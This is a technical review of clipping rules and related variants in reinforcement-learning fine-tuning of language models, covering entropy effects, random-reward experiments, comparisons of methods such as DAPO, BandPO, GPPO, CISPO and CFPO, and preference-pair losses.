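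To see whether the extra entropy was useful, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems and gave it 32 attempts at each test problem. Pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and mean@32 is the average accuracy of the attempts. Policies with the same mean@32 can have different pass@32 scores. For example, on a test of two problems, a policy that solves each problem half the time has a mean@32 of 50% and a pass@32 of almost 100%. A policy that always solves the first problem and never the second also has a mean@32 of 50%, but its pass@32 is only 50%.

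| Clip setting | Pass@32, average of four tests | Mean@32, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both clips at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Each score is a mean over three runs. On AIME 2024, removing the upper clip raised pass@32 from 26.3 to 38.2. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the average score fell from 88.3 to 85.7 with a standard deviation of 11.3, so one of the three runs probably did much worse than the others. The policy solved more problems at least once without becoming more accurate on a typical attempt.

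A sweep of 15 settings on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with ε_high between 0.2 and 0.3 and ε_low between 0.1 and 0.3, gave a similar result. Higher entropy went with higher pass@32 on school maths problems but had no clear relationship with mean@32. An engineer can raise entropy by widening the upper limit, as DAPO does, or by tightening the lower one. The lower limit needs care because entropy grew out of control at ε_low = 0.1 with all three upper limits, though not at 0.15.

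### What a coin-flip reward isolates

Random rewards make it possible to separate the effect of clipping from the effect of learning which answers are right, which are mixed when rewards are correct. If a fair coin decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, any assignment of rewards in a group is as likely as the one with the ones and zeros swapped, and the swap reverses the sign of every advantage. For any given set of responses, the unclipped gradients therefore average to zero over the coin flips, and so does the term E[A · s].

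The clip breaks this symmetry. Suppose other samples have moved a token's ratio to 1.3, and the token's own advantage is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Without the clip, its weights in the gradient are 1.3 and −1.3, which cancel on average. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the positive weight becomes 0, so the average is −0.65 and training lowers the token's probability back toward its old value. At a ratio of 0.7, the negative weight becomes 0, so the average is +0.35 and training raises the probability back toward its old value. The earlier formula for inverted verdicts gives the same pull when half of the verdicts are wrong.

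This calculation suggests one reason the upper clip has the stronger effect at equal settings. The average pull is half the ratio, so it is more than 0.6 for tokens with ratios above the interval and less than 0.4 for tokens with ratios below it. If similar numbers of rare tokens leave the interval on each side, the downward pull on entropy is larger and entropy falls.

Entropy fell when Park and colleagues trained small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with coin-flip rewards and equal upper and lower clipping limits. It also fell on the Qwen model when they gave rewards of 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, or drew them from a normal distribution. Disabling the upper clip while keeping the lower one made entropy rise.

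### Can random rewards improve a model?

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards greatly improved Qwen-Math models on MATH500. According to Chen and colleagues, Shao's group attributed the gain to the upper clip, which lets common tokens gain more probability than rare ones and so might strengthen answers that the model already favoured. Oertell and colleagues disputed the gains, attributing them to features of the algorithm and the evaluation. In their runs, random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

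In December 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the clip by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards, 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. With ε = 0.2, the clip fraction never exceeded 0.2%. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved when they disabled the clip, and some clipped runs got worse. With tighter clips of 0.15 and 0.1, the runs that succeeded all reached about 70%, while others failed to improve. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the original study, by Shao and colleagues, also had occasional high-scoring runs without the clip.

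Chen and colleagues also derive a bound showing that, at their settings, the average size of the unclipped part of the surrogate is at least about 17 times that of the upper clip's correction. They conclude that the clip can't supply a meaningful learning signal. But the bound compares absolute sizes, and under random rewards the unclipped parts have random signs and mostly cancel, while the corrections for tokens with positive advantages always have the same sign. If we repeatedly add a term of size 17 with a random sign and a term of size 1 with a fixed sign, the fixed-sign total exceeds the typical size of the random-sign total after about 300 repetitions.

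The figure of 17 also depends on the assumption that no token has a probability below one in a million. If the minimum is one in ten million, the same formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The runs without a clip are much better evidence that the gains don't require one.

### Entropy and stability without the clip

In the same experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The gradient from random rewards averages to zero without clipping, so the rise is a second-order effect. Random steps that average to zero can still change entropy overall, because steps in opposite directions can change it by different amounts.

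Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has two options. On average, a random update lowers entropy if the first option's probability is between 0.176 and 0.824, and raises it outside that range.

The shape of the entropy curve explains the limits. Entropy plotted against the log-odds of the first option is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at equal odds. Equal steps to either side lower the average entropy near the peak, where the curve bends downward, and raise it in the tails, where the curve bends upward.

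| Starting probability | Entropy before | Average entropy after a step of ±0.5 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.663 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.333 |

A language model has far more than two options, so they also estimated the corresponding quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. For 358 of the prompts, the policy was concentrated enough for random updates to raise entropy.

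Higher entropy didn't reliably mean better answers. Training the same model on harder AIME problems produced no clear trend in accuracy. Entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped runs, but both groups included improvements and declines in accuracy.

Removing the clip also made one run unstable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 unclipped steps of random-reward training. Its gradients then exploded around step 150, and accuracy dropped sharply. The model also improved with the clip. Chen and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-Math-7B for their main comparison partly because its shorter responses make gradient explosions less likely. Its stable unclipped runs are therefore weak evidence that other models can train stably without the clip.

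### Which models respond

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that a coin flip could reward. They measure the damage from random rewards as the total advantage that correct responses lose when coin flips replace the true verdicts. If n of G responses are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

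The formula also gives 1.75 for 2 correct responses, so it doesn't by itself favour strong models. With true verdicts, the correct responses would have received a total advantage of exactly n(G − n)/G before division by the standard deviation, so coin-flip verdicts remove all of it on average, whatever the model's strength. Smaller damage may explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but it doesn't explain where any improvement comes from.

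Mao and colleagues tested the influence of the starting model by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pre-training and the other from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training on a more selective mixture that included maths. The experiment had 16 paired runs for each set of responses.

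| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Both learners had the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so that number can't explain the difference between them. One run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% on responses that the earlier checkpoint had written.

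The prompt mattered too. They took a checkpoint from later in that second phase and replaced each question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best run started at 20.5% and ended at 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no measurement exceeded 23%.

They propose using random-reward training to probe what a model can nearly do already, since random rewards can't teach it which answers are correct. Very early in pre-training, OLMo-2 gained almost nothing on synthetic arithmetic from either correct or random rewards. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly afterwards, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the second phase, the average change from random rewards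 ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A single run, or the best of several, would be a poor measure of what a model can reach.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Park et al. and Chen et al. both found that, under random rewards, clipping both sides equally lowers entropy and removing the upper clip lets it rise. Their findings on performance are also compatible, because entropy tracked pass@32 in Park et al.'s experiments, while Chen et al. measured accuracy.

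The results conflict on accuracy under random rewards, and differences in set-up make the conflict hard to resolve. Chen and colleagues followed the settings of Shao and colleagues but used a different prompt, with an instruction to put the final answer in a box, where the checker looks for it. Qwen-Math is very sensitive to such instructions. Oertell and colleagues used different training problems, half the batch size and a fifth of the learning rate, and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Slower learning or truncated answers could hide a gain that appears under the other settings.

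Researchers also disagree about the role of memorised test problems. According to Mao and colleagues, Mingqi Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5's training data included benchmark questions, and reported no sustained gain from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic. OLMo-2 did gain on such arithmetic, but it had been trained on similar problems shortly before. Memorised answers may explain part of the Qwen-Math result, but they can't explain every gain from random rewards.

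## Choosing a replacement for the hard clip

The standard ratio clip gives a token's gradient its full weight up to a limit and no weight past it. Most of the proposed replacements differ in what they do past the limit, so they can be compared by one number, the weight w in

gradient from one token = w · A · ∇log π

Without a clip, w equals the probability ratio ρ. A weight of 0 removes the token from the update. A negative weight reverses the update, moving the token's probability back towards its old value.

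DAPO and BandPO keep the hard clip but move its limits. GPPO, CE-GPPO and CISPO hold the weight at a fixed value past the limits. Probability smoothing (PSPO), Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) and Decoupled Gradient Policy Optimization (DGPO) scale the weight with a continuous function. Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) replaces the clip with a penalty. GSPO uses one ratio for a whole response.

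The table gives each method's weight at four ratios, with ε = 0.2 for methods that use it. The GSPO row assumes a 1,000-token response in which only this token's probability has changed.

| Method | A > 0, ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.3 | ρ = 3 | A < 0, ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.3 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clip | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Standard clip | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
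| DAPO, upper limit 1.28 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| BandPO, old probability 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| GPPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| CISPO, floor 0.8 and cap 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CISPO, cap 1.2 only | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
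| PSPO, α = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 2.4 |
| SAPO | 0.47 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| DGPO, n = 1, m = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.90 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| CFPO | 1.75 | 1 | −0.65 | −27 | −0.75 | 1 | 3.25 | 33 |
| GSPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a ratio of 1, each method treats all tokens alike, so they all give the same first update after sampling, apart from PSPO's constant factor of 0.8. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) note in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* that CFPO and GRPO are equivalent when each batch gets a single update. By the earlier argument about resting points, a policy that has stopped moving under any of these rules with exact averages would also stay still without a clip. The choice of rule affects the path between batches, and matters more as the ratios move further from 1.

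### Moving the limits

Even DAPO's wider upper clipping limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise only slightly. A limit high enough to let them rise much further would no longer restrict increases for common tokens.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, make the limits depend on the token's old probability. They set a budget δ for the KL divergence from the old next-token distribution to the new one, then calculate how far a single token could move within it. Suppose the token's probability goes from p to rp. The divergence is smallest if all other tokens keep their relative proportions, and it then equals

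−p · log r − (1 − p) · log((1 − rp)/(1 − p))

This expression is zero at r = 1 and grows as r moves away from 1 in either direction, so setting it equal to δ gives one lower and one upper limit on r. At the recommended budget of δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

| Old probability | BandPO's limits on the ratio | Highest probability with a gradient, BandPO | Highest probability with a gradient, DAPO |
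|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 to 7.81 | 0.078 | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 to 2.20 | 0.22 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 to 1.31 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 to 1.08 | 0.97 | No limit |

The KL version has no closed-form solution, so the training code has to solve for the limits numerically or look them up in a table. Other measures of distance give simpler formulas. With total variation distance, the limits are 1 ± δ/p, so every token's probability can change by the same absolute amount.

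BandPO still checks only the sampled token. If the probabilities of the other tokens have changed relative to one another, the true divergence is larger than the formula's value, so a policy can stay within every limit and still exceed the divergence budget. The lower limits are also very loose for rare tokens, where the lower clip normally helps preserve entropy. A token with probability 0.01 and a negative advantage can fall to about 0.000025 before the clip takes effect.

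Li, Wang and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, using four updates per batch, and changed only the clip. They repeated each run three times. The scores below are average accuracies over 32 attempts at each problem in the maths competitions AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Model | Limits 0.8 and 1.2 | DAPO's limits | BandPO, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
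| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO's lead over DAPO's limits ranges from 0.8 to 3.1 points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the lead depends on the budget δ. Setting δ to 0.03 or 0.10 gave 20.4 and 20.3, no better than DAPO's limits. The 7-billion-parameter model was less sensitive to the budget, and all three budgets beat both fixed intervals.

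The training records for the 3-billion-parameter model fit BandPO's intended mechanism. With fixed limits, upper clips on tokens with probabilities below 0.2 made up about a fifth of all clipping, and briefly reached 60% early in the standard run. With BandPO, they made up almost none, although it clipped about the same fraction of tokens overall as the standard run. Entropy settled near 0.2 with BandPO, compared with 0.02 with the standard clip, so the loose lower limits evidently did not outweigh the effect of giving probabilities more room to rise.

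The tighter limits on common tokens also seem to help. When Li, Wang and colleagues restored DAPO's looser upper limit for those tokens, the average score fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four models.

### Keeping a fixed weight past the limits

Any hard limit discards gradients that could still be useful. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe that rare tokens at turning points in a solution often pass the upper limit after the first update on a batch. They also argue that discarding gradients below the lower limit slows learning from mistakes, because the policy has to sample similar failures again before it can correct them.

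Their method, gradient-preserving clipping policy optimization (GPPO), changes only the two cases in which the standard clip gives a weight of zero. For a positive advantage above the upper limit, the standard objective is the constant 1.2A. GPPO writes it as

1.2 · (ρ / sg(ρ)) · A

where sg, for stop-gradient, makes the software treat ρ as a fixed number. The fraction always equals 1, so the objective has the same value as before, but its gradient is now 1.2 · A · ∇log π. Below the lower limit, tokens with negative advantages keep a weight of 0.8 in the same way.

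MiniMax introduced CISPO in its 2025 report on the MiniMax-M1 model. CISPO truncates the weights, so they are bounded for both signs of the advantage. It differs most from GPPO when a token has a negative advantage and a high ratio. If the ratio is 3, for example, GPPO keeps the full weight of 3, as PPO does, while CISPO reduces it to 1.2. CISPO thus provides a bounded correction, which the dual clip can't. *Klear-Reasoner* defends the full weight as the more cautious choice because it corrects a bad token faster.

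GPPO's fixed weight causes a new problem below the lower limit. If a token with a negative advantage keeps a weight of 0.8 however rare it becomes, each update shrinks its probability by a similar factor. Without a clip, the weight is ρ, so the updates weaken as the token becomes rarer. Making rare tokens even rarer also lowers entropy.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CE-GPPO*, therefore multiply the two fixed weights by separate coefficients, β₁ below the lower limit and β₂ above the upper one. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, the method is ordinary PPO. Their experiments show that the coefficients work as entropy controls:

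- On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5 made entropy fall fast, and accuracy declined once entropy had dropped far enough.
- On a 7-billion-parameter model, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1 made entropy rise early in training without a clear gain in accuracy. Raising β₁ to 0.5 partway through a run with those settings stopped a late rise in entropy and improved the results.

In the main comparison, two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models were trained on about 30,000 maths problems for up to 1,000 steps. The reported results are average accuracies on five maths tests.

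| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 60.8 |
| GRPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| GRPO, DAPO's limits | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 1 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.75, β₂ = 1 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

The better value of β₁ differs between the two models, so the largest gains over DAPO's limits, 2.5 and 3.0 points, depend on choosing the value for each model after seeing the results. If both models use β₁ = 0.5, the smaller gain is 0.8 points, and if both use β₁ = 0.75, it is 1.7. An entropy bonus, an older remedy, was harder to tune in the same experiments. A coefficient of 0.001 did not stop entropy from collapsing, and 0.003 made it explode.

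The evidence for GPPO itself is weaker. *Klear-Reasoner* plots accuracy during training for GPPO, CISPO and DAPO's clipping limits, and GPPO finishes ahead on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. All three methods trained stably. Reinforcement learning raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 75.6% to 83.2%, but the recipe also included a supervised loss on the policy's own correct answers. In a separate 100-step test with GRPO, adding that loss alone raised the score by 1.2 points.

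### Fading the weight

A fixed weight still has a corner at each limit. Continuous functions can remove the corner, or at least let the weight decline past it, but the three methods in this group differ more than their descriptions suggest.

Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, mix the new probability with the old one before computing the ratio. If the old probability has share α in the mix, the ratio ρ becomes (1 − α)ρ + α, and the code doesn't clip the result. The weight is then (1 − α)ρ, the unclipped weight times a constant, so it doesn't fade at any ratio.

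PSPO uses the smoothed policy only inside the loss and generates the next batch with the unsmoothed policy. The unsmoothed policy's gradient is the ordinary one times 1 − α, as the derivation by Dwyer and colleagues shows. They argue that smoothing does more than reduce the learning rate because it keeps the smoothed policy close to the old one, but this does not constrain the unsmoothed policy. With Adam, even the factor of 1 − α nearly disappears, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. PSPO's results are therefore best read as results for training without a clip.

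SAPO, which Gao, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, does fade the weight. It replaces the ratio in the objective with (4/τ) · σ(τ(ρ − 1)), where σ is the sigmoid function and τ sets how quickly the gradient declines. Differentiating gives

w = ρ · 4σ(τ(ρ − 1)) · (1 − σ(τ(ρ − 1)))

The standard settings are τ = 1 for positive advantages and τ = 1.05 for negative ones, so the weight fades slightly faster for negative advantages. The weight declines slowly at first. It is about the same at a ratio of 3 as at 1.3, and it falls to 0.16 at a ratio of 6.

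Dwyer and colleagues compared these methods on small Qwen models, with three runs each and the same number of training tokens. The "one update" row uses each batch once, without a clip. The scores are accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K data | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K and MATH data | Qwen2.5-1.5B, both datasets | Qwen2-Math-1.5B, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clip | 54.1 | 49.4 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
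| One update per batch | 56.0 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| PSPO | 53.0 | 50.9 | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| SAPO | 31.8 | 50.3 | not reported | 79.2 |

The simplest method did best in three of the four columns and came within 1.5 points of the best in the fourth. PSPO has a large lead over the clip only on Qwen2-Math-1.5B, where every alternative in the table beat the clip by at least 8 points, so the clipped run may have been unusually poor. On the harder MATH problems, PSPO led the one-update method by about 1 to 2 points when both were trained on the two datasets.

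SAPO's results range from 22 points below the clip's to 9 points above. Its developers reported gains over GRPO and GSPO on a model with 30 billion parameters, and Dwyer and colleagues had to adapt it to an older version of their training software. They also limited responses to 128 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models produce, and counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

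Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) motivate DGPO with a criticism of GPPO and CISPO in *From log π to π*. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, a fixed weight on ∇log π is equivalent to a weight on ∇π that grows without limit as π approaches zero. They say this divergence destabilises training.

Whether the gradient stays bounded depends on the variable it is taken with respect to. For a softmax policy, the derivative of log π with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − π, which never exceeds 1, so the gradient at the network's output stays bounded. The underlying concern is still sound, because this gradient doesn't shrink as the token's probability approaches zero.

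For a negative advantage, DGPO makes the weight on ∇log π fade as the ratio ρ falls below the lower limit, setting it to ρⁿ⁺¹/(1 − ε)ⁿ. For a positive advantage above the upper limit, the weight is (1 + ε)^(1/m) · ρ^(1 − 1/m). Both formulas equal the unclipped weight ρ at their limits, so the weight doesn't jump there. With ε = 0.2 and n = 1, a token that has fallen to half its old probability gets a weight of 0.31, and one that has fallen to a tenth gets 0.0125. On the upper side, m = 1 gives GPPO's fixed weight of 1.2, while with m = 2 the weight grows with the square root of ρ, more slowly than it would without a clip.

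Fu, Lin and colleagues tested DGPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models under heavy reuse (16 updates per batch). DGPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO on six maths tests at all three model sizes: 52.7 against 48.4 at 1.5 billion parameters, 62.0 against 58.9 at 7 billion, and 56.7 against 53.6 at 14 billion. GPPO, CE-GPPO and CISPO collapsed late in training.

Three details weaken the result. The GRPO baseline used limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and no run in the comparison used DAPO's limits. The best values of n and m differed between the two smaller models, and the search for them used AIME 2025, one of the six tests in the average. With n = m = 2, the 7-billion-parameter model became unstable and did worse than GRPO.

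### Replacing the clip with a penalty

Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xie and colleagues developed for simulated control tasks, adds the pull back towards the interval that the standard clip lacks. CFPO applies the same objective to language models without a critic:

L = ρA − |A| · (ρ − 1)² / (2ε)

For a positive advantage, the weight is ρ · (1 − (ρ − 1)/ε). It reaches zero when the ratio ρ is 1 + ε and is negative above that, so with ε = 0.2 the unique best ratio for a single token is 1.2. For a negative advantage, it is 0.8.

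The penalty also responds more gradually than the clip when samples conflict. In the earlier example of a token with three positive samples and two negative ones, CFPO's objective peaks at a ratio of 1.04, compared with 1.2 for the clipped objective, because the five penalties add up while the advantages mostly cancel.

The new problem is that the weights are unbounded. If the ratio of a token with a negative advantage has risen to 3, its weight is 33, eleven times what it would be without a clip. The update still moves the token's probability in the right direction, but one rare token could dominate a batch. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when the ratio's denominator comes from the sampling software's probabilities. If a mismatch between the sampling and training software puts a token's ratio at 1.3 before any update, its weight is 3.25 if its advantage is negative and −0.65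 if it is positive.

Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and varied the number of training passes over each batch. With 8 passes, GRPO collapsed on the two smaller models, and with 16 it collapsed on the largest too. CFPO did not collapse on any of the three with 8 passes, but with 16 it broke down on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

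Where both methods were stable, CFPO was no more accurate. The two did about equally well on MATH500, but CFPO did worse on GSM8K at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, where its models more often left answers unfinished or switched languages. When training started from instruction-tuned versions of the models, both methods were about equally accurate.

In a second training framework, splitting each fresh batch into as many as eight parts, with one update on each, didn't cause a collapse by itself, but passing over the same data eight times made training unstable. The two effects added up, so four passes could be safe alone but unsafe when combined with many small updates.

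CFPO's best results come from training Llama3-8B on a learned reward. The baseline was RLOO, a clipped method that scores each response against the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | RLOO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
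| IFEval, exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

RLOO's answers grew longer during training, which accounts for the gap between its two AlpacaEval scores. CFPO's answers stayed about the same length, and it preserved more of the model's other abilities. Çağatan and colleagues used the software's default settings for both methods, so the experiment shows only that CFPO preserves more abilities at those settings. It doesn't show that the clip caused the loss of abilities, because a clipped run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have kept them too.

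### Measuring change over a larger unit

To reduce the noise in single-token ratios, GSPO uses their geometric mean over the response:

s = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

All T tokens get the weight s, or zero if the response is clipped. With the published limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, s is close to 1 for any response that keeps its gradient, and a jump in one token's probability has little effect on the other tokens' weights.

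A jump in one token's probability can still determine whether GSPO discards the whole response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token whose probability triples raises s to 1.0011, and if the advantage is positive, GSPO discards all 1,000 tokens. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the same jump raises s to only 1.0001, and GSPO keeps the response. The mean can also hide large changes, because a token whose probability triples cancels out one whose probability falls to a third.

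*CE-GPPO* tests GSPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. GSPO averaged 54.3 despite discarding nearly 15% of tokens, compared with 49.1 for GRPO and 54.9 for CE-GPPO. This is some of the better evidence for any method here, because a test from a paper proposing a competing method is unlikely to be biased in GSPO's favor.

Entropy-ratio clipping also uses a larger unit than the single token, the whole next-token distribution. It compares the entropy of that distribution before and after the updates and removes the token's gradient if the ratio of the two entropies leaves a set range. Suppose the sampled token stays at a probability of 0.5, while the other half of the probability moves from five tokens at 0.1 each to a single token at 0.5. The sampled token's probability ratio is still 1, so clipping that ratio would not limit the change, but entropy has fallen from 1.50 to 0.69. The method adds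 this check to DAPO and GPPO and keeps their limits on individual ratios.

### Comparisons by other teams

Developers testing their own methods ran most of the experiments above, on models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Some of their baselines are other teams' methods, which allows a rough cross-check. The table gives each method's change in average accuracy relative to GRPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 in the same paper.

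| Method | Tested by | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO's limits | *CE-GPPO* | +3.3 (1.5B), +4.0 (7B) |
| DAPO's limits | Li, Wang and colleagues | +2.1 (1.5B), +2.9 (3B), −0.7 (7B), +2.5 (8B) |
| GSPO | *CE-GPPO* | +5.2 (1.5B) |
| CISPO with a floor | *CE-GPPO* | −1.5 (1.5B) |
| CISPO with a floor | Fu, Lin and colleagues | −0.6 (1.5B), +0.4 (7B) |
| GPPO | Fu, Lin and colleagues | −2.8 (1.5B), −3.9 (7B) |
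| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.75, β₂ = 1 | Fu, Lin and colleagues | +0.8 (1.5B), +0.1 (7B) |

DAPO's wider upper limit helped in five of six comparisons, which makes it the best-replicated change. In the sixth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 0.7 points, although the same model gained 4 points in the other paper. The run that gained lasted up to 1,000 steps, compared with 500 for the run that lost, and a wider limit may matter more once entropy has had time to collapse.

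CE-GPPO's gain over GRPO nearly vanished when Fu, Lin and colleagues tested it. *CE-GPPO* reports improvements of 5.0 and 7.0 points with the same coefficients and two starting models, but Fu, Lin and colleagues used different problems and tests, and 16 updates per batch. Their table omits the starting models' scores. *CE-GPPO* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.5 on AIME 2024 before training, while Fu, Lin and colleagues report 48.2 after training with GRPO and 55.5 with DGPO. The two papers may have graded answers differently, but it isn't clear how much any method in the later comparison improved that model.

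For CISPO, the large-scale evidence contradicts the small-scale tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which presents a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve of accuracy against compute for each run and compared the levels at which the curves flatten out. CISPO and GSPO levelled off at higher accuracy than DAPO's loss. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO, and they chose it for ScaleRL.

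A difference in formulas may explain part of the conflict. MiniMax tuned only CISPO's cap and set no effective floor, and ScaleRL also uses only a cap. The two small-scale tests in which CISPO collapsed used a floor of 0.8, which keeps pushing down tokens that have almost disappeared. With only a cap, these tokens are weighted by ρ, so the push fades as their probability falls. No experiment has isolated the floor, and *Klear-Reasoner* reports a stable CISPO run, so the amount of reuse probably matters too.

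### Which rule to use

Keeping, replacing or removing the standard clip makes no difference if each batch gets only one update. With about four updates per batch, DAPO's limits are a sensible default because they are simple and several teams have found them helpful. BandPO is worth trying if entropy still falls too fast and most clipped tokens are rare, but its budget δ needs tuning on small models.

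If generating text takes so much compute that each batch has to be used for many updates, splitting a large batch into many small updates is safer than passing over the same data repeatedly. CFPO tolerated more passes than GRPO did but was somewhat slower early in training, and DGPO did best with 16 updates per batch. Each finding comes from a single team. Neither supports making 16 full passes over a batch, which broke CFPO on two of three models.

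For mixture-of-experts models, GSPO and the version of CISPO with only a cap have the best support. Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained such a model stably with GSPO and didn't need to reuse the old policy's experts, which GRPO had required. MiniMax-M1, which was trained with CISPO, is also a mixture-of-experts model, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues applied their CISPO recipe to another, Llama 4 Scout. The experiments with BandPO, GPPO, CE-GPPO, PSPO, DGPO and CFPO all used models without experts. CFPO looks like the riskiest of these to use on a mixture-of-experts model, because its weights grow with the square of the ratio.

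## Choosing a loss when training on preference pairs

Some fine-tuning methods train on a fixed dataset of preference pairs and never sample from the policy during training. Each pair contains a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred, and one the annotator rejected. These methods have no old policy and no ratio clip, so the shape of the loss determines when a pair counts as learned well enough.

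### One margin, several losses

The formula for the intended optimum, rearranged, gives the reward of a response as β · log(π_opt/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Replacing π_opt with the policy in training gives the margin:

z = β · [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. Every pair starts at z = 0 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. If training then doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, z becomes β · log 4, or 0.139 at β = 0.1.

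Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that several published methods differ mainly in the function of z that they minimise. In the table, "push" is the negative of the function's slope, so a positive push raises the margin.

| Loss | Formula | Push at z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^−z) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
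| Hinge (SLiC-HF) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (1 − z)² | 12 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
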